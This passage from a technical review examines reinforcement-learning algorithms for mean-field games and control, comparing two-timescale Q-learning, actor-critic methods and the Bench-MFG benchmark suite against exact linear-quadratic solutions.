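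Each player's cost is about fifteen times as high at the equilibrium as at the social optimum. When the average is m, a player's preferred position is 0.4 + 0.5m. At the social optimum this is 0.43, well above the average, and a player who moves there cuts their total cost by about a fifth. If everyone does this, the average rises and so does the preferred position, until the two meet at 0.8. There the term 5m² adds 3.2 per unit of time to every player's cost, and no player can reduce it alone. In this game, measuring any one of the average, the average cost or exploitability would show which solution an algorithm has found.

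The planner's formula describes where a planner's policy settles in the long run if costs at each moment depend on the current average. Angiuli and colleagues also treat it as the solution when the population starts in the long-run distribution of whatever policy the planner picks. But in that version the distribution stays constant, so discounting no longer matters, and the best gain is √(2(c₁ + c₃)) = 1.22 instead of 0.82. The best average is still 0.054, so comparing averages is safer than comparing gains.

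### One algorithm with two speeds

The usual nested-loop algorithm for an equilibrium finds a best response before it updates the population. An algorithm for the social optimum reverses the order, holding the policy fixed until the population settles and then improving the policy. Angiuli and colleagues replace both nested loops with a single loop that updates the policy and the population at every step, but at different speeds. The idea is that the slower one stays almost fixed while the faster one adjusts.

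The learner follows one player and never observes the population. It keeps a Q-table and an estimate μ of the population's distribution. When the player takes action a in state x and arrives in x′, the learner updates

μ ← μ + ρ_μ [ δ(x) − μ ]

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + ρ_Q [ cost + γ min Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ].

Here δ(x) is the distribution with everyone in state x, γ is the one-step discount factor, and the minimum is over next actions b. The cost is computed with μ, the population distribution estimated from one player's history. The method should approach the equilibrium when ρ_μ is much smaller than ρ_Q, and the social optimum when ρ_μ is much larger.

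The experiments used 80,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each. States ran from −1.5 to 2.5 and actions from −1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1, and the learner chose a random action 15 per cent of the time. The rates fell as powers of the number of episodes (for μ) or of visits to a state-action pair (for Q):

| | Exponent for Q | Exponent for μ | ρ_μ in the last episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.00007 |
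| Planner's problem | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Angiuli and colleagues report that the learned policies and distributions approached the formula for the equilibrium with the first setting and the formula for the social optimum with the second. Over ten runs, they measured the squared error in the average and the mean squared error in the actions, the latter over the states that hold 99 per cent of the population. In the game, the error in the average and its variation between runs fell during training. In the planner's problem, the error kept oscillating because a large ρ_μ gives much weight to the latest samples. An exponent of 0.15 also violates the standard conditions for convergence, which require the squares of the rates to have a finite sum. Averaging over the last 10,000 episodes removed much of the noise. The paper plots all these errors but gives no numerical values.

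Angiuli and colleagues plot results from a grid algorithm against a continuous formula and do not address the error from this mismatch. Shocks have a standard deviation of only 0.3 cells per step, so if the simulation moves players to the centre of a cell after every step, rounding would lower the best gain from 0.82 to about 0.68 but hardly change the average.

### Can speed alone change the answer?

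The claim that the ratio of speeds selects the solution has a difficulty. When both updates have come to rest on average, the Q-table describes a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that this best response produces. This is an equilibrium by definition, whatever the two speeds are. The speeds can determine whether the method comes to rest, but with a single estimate μ and very small steps, they cannot make it rest at a social optimum.

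The size of the steps offers another explanation for the experiments. The learner adds the player's current state to μ before it computes the cost. In the planner's setting, the player therefore makes up a share w = ρ_μ of the population that it faces. When it moves, the measured average moves too, and the player has to count part of its effect on the crowd, as a planner would. On the real line, a constant share w leads to a long-run average of

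m = c₃c₄ / [ c₃ + c₁(1 − c₂)(1 − c₂w) + c₅w ].

This is the equilibrium for w = 0 and the social optimum for w = 1. For the final value of 0.18 it gives about 0.23, much closer to the planner's 0.054 than to 0.8. The estimate is rough because it ignores the grid and the random actions, but it suggests that the fast setting moves towards the social optimum without quite reaching it, and would drift back towards the equilibrium if ρ_μ kept shrinking.

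Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control*, changed the planner's version of the algorithm to prove convergence. Their proof requires a separate population estimate for every state-action pair (x, a), which the learner gets by simulating a player who always takes action a in state x and otherwise follows the current policy. Q(x, a) then reflects the population that would result if everyone took action a in state x. This gives the planner's version information that a single estimate lacks, but on the grid of the 2020 experiments it would require 41 × 21 = 861 simulated players, while the version for the game still needs only one.

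The proof covers finite states and actions and an infinite horizon. It begins with exact expectations, then replaces them with samples, and finally treats a learner that updates only the entry it has just visited. Policies must be slightly random so that a small change in Q cannot cause a jump in behaviour, and this smoothing limits how close the result gets to the exact solution.

*Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, by An, Lu and colleagues (2024), analyzes the original algorithm again. The 2023 proof applies when one rate becomes negligible compared with the other, whereas An and colleagues fix both rates and allow any ratio between them. They combine the errors in μ and Q into one quantity and show that it shrinks at a speed that depends explicitly on the two rates. Their assumptions include bounded costs and a mixing condition, under which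 the influence of a player's starting state fades at some minimum speed.

### Continuous states and measured errors

*Convergence of Actor-Critic Learning for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Control* (Fouque, Laurière and Zhang, 2025) extends the method to continuous states and actions. One neural network represents the policy and another the value function, so the policy, the value function and the population estimate now update at three different speeds. For the game, the value function updates fastest, then the policy, then the population estimate. For the planner's problem, the population estimate updates fastest, then the value function, then the policy. The planner's version divides states into 6 intervals and actions into 7, and keeps one population estimate for each of the 42 combinations.

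They tested both versions on the same linear-quadratic family, but with c₅ = 1 instead of 5. The equilibrium average is still 0.8, because c₅ does not affect it, and the planner's average rises to 0.192. Over four settings of the learning rates, the average absolute errors were:

| Learned quantity | Game | Planner's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | 0.028–0.036 | 0.044–0.053 |
| Action | 0.045–0.050 | 0.057–0.075 |
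| Value | 0.046–0.058 | 0.049–0.065 |

The two exact averages are 0.61 apart, and the two exact policies differ by 0.50 in every state. The errors are much smaller than these distances, so each version clearly ended near its own solution. The accuracy is less impressive, because a player in equilibrium takes actions with an average size of only 0.15, which makes an error of 0.05 about a third of a typical action.

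The errors in the game are also weak evidence of how well the method learns the population. In those runs, each new state received a weight of 10⁻⁶ in the population estimate. If the runs lasted 200,000 steps, like the main experiment, all new states made up only 18 per cent of the final estimate. The average would then have had to start close to the right value to end within 0.036 of it.

In a two-dimensional version of the game, Fouque and colleagues found that using separate population estimates made the planner's distribution much more accurate than it was under an earlier actor-critic method that lacked them. This fits the argument that one estimate is not enough.

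Their convergence theorem assumes that each of the three learning processes has a unique stable resting point. For the population in this family, stability requires c₁c₂ < c₁ + c₃, so that each player's preferred point moves less than the average does. The parameters used here satisfy this condition, since the preferred point moves half as far as the average. But the theorem also requires the next-state distributions of any two players to overlap by some minimum amount, however far apart the players are. On an unbounded line with normally distributed shocks, this overlap shrinks to zero as the distance between players grows, so the linear-quadratic experiments fall outside the theorem. The proof also uses a value function linear in its parameters, whereas the experiments use neural networks.

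Players can also cooperate within groups while the groups compete. Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Control Games*, prove convergence for a Q-learning method with three speeds in the limit of many large groups. The 2025 paper gives a linear-quadratic example, in which players respond both to the average of the whole population and to that of their own group. With a tilde for the constants that concern the group, the long-run average is

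m = c₃c₄ / [ c₃ + c₁(1 − c₂) + c̃₁(1 − c̃₂)² + c̃₅ ].

The term for the whole population has the same form as in the equilibrium, and the terms for the group have the same form as in the social optimum. An algorithm would therefore settle at a different average if it treated the group's average as fixed, or the whole population's average as under the group's control.

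## What success on this game does not show

Researchers have tested most algorithms for mean-field games on isolated examples, often linear-quadratic models or simple grid worlds. In *Bench-MFG*, Magnino and colleagues object that such examples miss much of the variety of real interactions, and that an algorithm successful in one kind of game may fail badly in another. The objection applies to the test game because it is easy in an unusual way: from a symmetric start, the first best response is already the equilibrium policy. *Bench-MFG* attempts to supply common benchmark problems, which Laurière and colleagues had also called important.

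### Five classes of games

The suite sorts games by how the population affects a player. All its games are stationary, meaning they go on forever, later rewards count for less, and a solution is one policy and one population distribution that the policy leaves unchanged.

| Class | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | The population affects neither rewards nor movements | Players on a row of seven positions earn more the further right they are, and pay to move |
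| Contractive | Best responses to two different populations always produce two populations that are closer together | Two places, with a switching cost so high that everyone stays |
| Monotone | Rewards satisfy Lasry-Lions monotonicity | Players want to be near a bar on a beach but dislike crowds |
| Potential | Rewards are the slopes of a single function of the population | Players spread out over four connected rooms to avoid each other |
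| Dynamics-coupled | The population affects movements | Players choose how much to socialise, and infection is likelier when more people are ill |

The classes overlap, since the game with four rooms is both monotone and potential. In the suite's version of rock-paper-scissors, players earn the share of the population that they beat minus the share that beats them. This game has no potential, but it satisfies the monotonicity inequality with equality.

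The contractive class is almost empty. Magnino and colleagues prove that if states and actions are finite, and the best response is always unique and changes continuously with the population, then the best response is the same for every population. This is because a unique best response picks one action in each state and cannot change gradually from one action to another. In the example, players therefore ignore the crowd. The proof also assumes that players are occasionally reset to a random place, because otherwise any split between the two places would last forever. A stationary version of the test game would have the same problem, since any average can sustain itself.

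### Where the test game belongs

The pull K makes the test game dynamics-coupled. Without the pull and the cross term, it is a potential game. Adding a few players at position x changes the population's variance in proportion to (x − m)², apart from a constant that is the same for every x. The running reward −(κ/2)(m − x)² is therefore the slope of

−(κ/2) × (variance of the population),

since a constant does not affect a player's choice. Guo and Laurière list fictitious play among the methods that have convergence guarantees in potential games under regularity conditions, so its success on a game of this kind is not very surprising.

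The potential also gives a simpler reason why the game is not Lasry-Lions monotone. According to *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022), a cost that comes from a potential is Lasry-Lions monotone when the potential is convex under mixing populations, and displacement monotone when it is convex under moving players. A population gathered at 0 and another gathered at 1 both have zero variance. A half-and-half mixture of them has a variance of ¼, so mixing raises the cost and Lasry-Lions monotonicity fails. If every player instead moves to ½, the variance remains zero.

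*Bench-MFG* has no class for displacement monotone games, although this property guarantees a unique equilibrium in many games where players attract each other. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (Mészáros and Mou, 2021) proves existence and uniqueness for any horizon. Its result allows quadratic costs, which the theorem of Gangbo and colleagues excludes, so it comes closer to covering the test game, at least without the game's pull and cross term.

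### Which methods succeeded where

Magnino and colleagues compared eight methods, all of which had the rules of the game to hand. For each fixed example, they chose the settings with the lowest final exploitability, averaged over four runs. The best method varied from game to game:

- Policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy and then switches to the actions that look best, did best in the no-interaction and contractive examples.
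- Online mirror descent did best on the beach and in the four rooms.
- A softened form of policy iteration did best in rock-paper-scissors and in a game where crowds physically block movement.
- MF-PSO, their own method, did best in the epidemic. It moves a swarm of candidate policies towards the least exploitable ones found so far.

Unexpectedly, fictitious play also converged in games that are not monotone. Online mirror descent usually reached the lowest exploitability but was very sensitive to its settings.

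Fictitious play succeeds easily on the test game, but it did not bring normalised exploitability below 0.01 on the epidemic game. Guo and Laurière ran a version of the epidemic game with a horizon of 50 steps and gave several methods similar amounts of computing time. Only MF-OMO with the Adam optimiser got below 0.01.

A fixed example can also favour a method by accident, so the suite generates random games, called MF-Garnets. It draws basic rewards and transition probabilities at random, then lets the population change them through random coefficients. The population's influence either adds to the basic values (the additive form) or scales them (the multiplicative form). The table shows average final exploitability over ten games with 5 states and multiplicative rewards, and over ten with 25 states and additive rewards.

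| Method | 5 states, additive movements | 5 states, multiplicative movements | 25 states, additive movements | 25 states, multiplicative movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best responses | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 | 0.041 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| MF-PSO | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

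MF-PSO was the best method in the first column and the worst in the last two. In random games with 400 states, its exploitability was about 5.4, while fictitious play and most other methods stayed below 0.02.

Some failures were rare, which the averages don't show. In the second column, the exploitability of repeated best responses had a standard deviation of 0.219, three times its mean. Ten non-negative scores can reach this ratio only if nine are practically zero. The method therefore solved nine games and had an exploitability of about 0.73 on the tenth. A researcher who had tried only one game of this type would probably have missed the failure.

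Larger random games were easier for the simple methods. This is likely because the random influences of many states partly cancel when the population is spread out, so each player's problem depends less on the crowd. If so, adding states does not by itself make a game a better test of how a method handles interaction.

The suite has no finite-horizon games, so it cannot test whether a method learns a policy that changes over time, which the test game requires. It also does not yet test deep learning from samples. Magnino and colleagues name both as future work.

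### The beach bar

Perrin and colleagues followed the linear-quadratic game with one that has no closed-form solution. Players stand at 100 places around a circle, one of which has a bar. They start evenly spread, and at each of 15 steps they can stay or move one place left or right. The reward is higher closer to the bar and a little lower for moving, and it includes a term, −log μ(x), that penalises crowded places. The game simplifies the Santa Fe bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too full. This simplified game has become a common test. For example, *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) uses OpenSpiel's version with 10 states.

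Players soon gathered around the bar without all crowding into it. If they could choose their places freely, they would spread out until closeness minus log μ(x) was the same everywhere. If closeness fell by 1 with each place away from the bar, 46 per cent of them would be at the bar and 17 per cent at each neighbouring place. In the test game without noise, by contrast, nothing would stop the whole population from ending up at a single point.

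With backward induction, exploitability in the beach bar game fell at a rate of about 1/t, as it did in the test game, but the explanations differ. The beach bar game is monotone, so the theorem for the continuous-time version of fictitious play applies. In the test game, exploitability fell because the starting policy lost weight in the average.

Success on this game does not show that an algorithm can learn the shape of the population, because players respond only to the average. For a player at 0, a population split evenly between −10 and 10 is the same as one gathered at 0. An algorithm can therefore represent the whole population by one number per step, and errors in the rest of the distribution do not harm its policy. In the beach game, players need to know how crowded each place is. Magnino, Shao and colleagues built a version with continuous positions, which requires estimating a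 density. For methods without a model of the density, they placed a small bell curve on each simulated player and added the curves up. The width chosen for these curves affects the result, whereas estimating an average requires no such choice.

Common noise in the test game moves every player by the same distance and leaves the feedback gain unchanged. In Wu and colleagues' version of the bar game, a random event midway through determines whether the bar is open, and players dislike crowds only while it is open. They therefore have to choose their positions before they know whether crowds will matter to them. The two games can also rank methods differently, as they did for Wu and colleagues' population-aware policies.

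The test game has only one equilibrium for a given initial distribution, so it cannot show which equilibrium a method tends to select when there are several, or whether it selects the same one each time. Magnino and colleagues report that methods with similar exploitability can reach different equilibria. Guo and Laurière measured how much the algorithm's starting point matters in a game with five states, where everyone gathering in state 1, 2 or 3 is an equilibrium. They started MF-OMO from 20 random points near each equilibrium and repeated this for neighbourhoods of different sizes. In every group, at least 95 per cent of runs reached a normalised exploitability below 0.001. The share of runs that ended closest to the equilibrium they had started near was 65 to 75 per cent for the smallest neighbourhood and 25 to 45 per cent for the largest.

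### What a known answer can catch

Most of these richer games have no formula for the equilibrium, so exploitability is the only measure of an algorithm's success. But the code that computes exploitability usually shares its simulator with the learning algorithm. If the simulator is wrong, the algorithm may solve the wrong game and still get an exploitability score of zero.

Suppose a programmer multiplies the shocks in the test game by Δ instead of √Δ. The equilibrium gains do not depend on the size of the noise, so the learned policy is still correct and has zero exploitability. But in the discrete-time game on the real line, the population's long-run variance is 0.39 instead of 3.93. Comparing the variance with the formula would reveal the error. Guo and colleagues warn that researchers often rewrite population dynamics and solvers from scratch for each publication, which makes errors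 more likely.

Exploitability also changes little with small errors in the gain or with the effects of time steps and rounding, so the earlier table of checks uses gains and variances as well.

These advantages are limited to the code that the game uses. A correct gain is not evidence that a routine for estimating local density works, because the test game never calls that routine.

### Harder games that keep a formula

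Magnino and colleagues recommend comparing every new method with repeated best responses, and using games on which this simple method fails. The original test game does not meet that standard, but a small change to its costs does. Leave out the pull, the cross term and the terminal penalty, and let the running cost be

½a² + (κ/2)(x − sm)² + (h/2)(x − z)².

Players now want to be near s times the average and near a fixed target z. Write k for h + κ(1 − s). If k is positive, the equilibrium average is

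m(t) = m* + [m(0) − m*] cosh(√k (T − t)) / cosh(√k T), where m* = hz/k.

If k is negative, cosh becomes cos and √k becomes √|k|. The equilibrium policy is

a = m′ + η(m − x), with η(t) = √(κ + h) tanh(√(κ + h) (T − t)),

where m′ is the speed of the average.

Suppose players expect a slightly wrong path of the average. The best response to it reproduces the most persistent part of the error, multiplied by

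f = κs / [κ + h + (π/2T)²].

The table uses κ = 0.5 and T = 3, with a starting average of 10 and a target at 0. The last two columns show how much of the error remains after ten rounds.

| Players want to be near | s | h | Final average | f | Repeated best responses | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.65 | 1.3% | 47% |
| The average and the target | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.39 | below 0.01% | 26% |
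| 1.3 times the average | 1.3 | 0 | 25 | 0.84 | 17% | 72% |
| −2 times the average | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.29 | 1,300% | 0.1% |

Adding a fixed target makes the average move, so a symmetric start no longer reveals the answer. But it also makes players less dependent on each other, and errors shrink faster. Changing the weight s is more useful. When s is 1.3, players try to go further than the crowd, and fictitious play becomes very slow. When s is −2, they avoid the side that the crowd is on. Repeated best responses then overshoot further each time, while fictitious play converges quickly. A negative s also makes the reward Lasry-Lions monotone, because the integral in that condition is κs(m₁ − m₂)². Varying s can therefore test a method both on games that satisfy the condition and on games that don't, all with exact solutions.

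Angiuli and colleagues use a target and a weight of 1.5 in their discounted game. They derive a formula for how the population average changes over time. With their parameters, the gap between this average and its long-run value of 0.8 halves about every 1.4 units of time. However, they compare learned policies only with the long-run solution, so the experiments do not test whether a method can track the average as it changes. *Efficient and Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Control Games* (2025) uses a related game with separate averages for a player's own group and the whole population, and also compares its results with analytical solutions.

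All these variants still depend only on averages. A crowding term like the one in the beach bar game changes that and can keep a formula. Consider a very long game on the real line, again without the pull, where a player pays ½a² for effort, (h/2)x² for being away from 0 and α log μ(x) for crowding. If the population has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, then α log μ(x) equals −αx²/(2v) plus a constant. Crowding therefore lowers the penalty on distance from h to h − α/v. The best gain is √(h − α/v), and a population with gain g has variance σ²/(2g). Combining the two gives

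g = √(h + α²/σ⁴) − α/σ².

With h = 0.5 and σ = 3, raising α from 0 to 9 lowers the gain from 0.71 to 0.22 and raises the variance from 6.4 to 20. The average is 0 in both cases, so a method that tracks only the average would get this game wrong.

Adding dimensions makes the game harder in a different way. If players move in a plane and the two coordinates do not affect each other, the one-dimensional formula still applies to each coordinate, but a table for the original grid game would grow from about 225,000 entries to 1.7 billion. The larger game tests whether a neural network can replace the table, but a method could still treat the coordinates separately. Linking the coordinates through the costs or movements prevents this. One then has to solve matrix equations and check that an equilibrium exists, which is not guaranteed in two dimensions, as the example by Bensoussan and colleagues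 showed.
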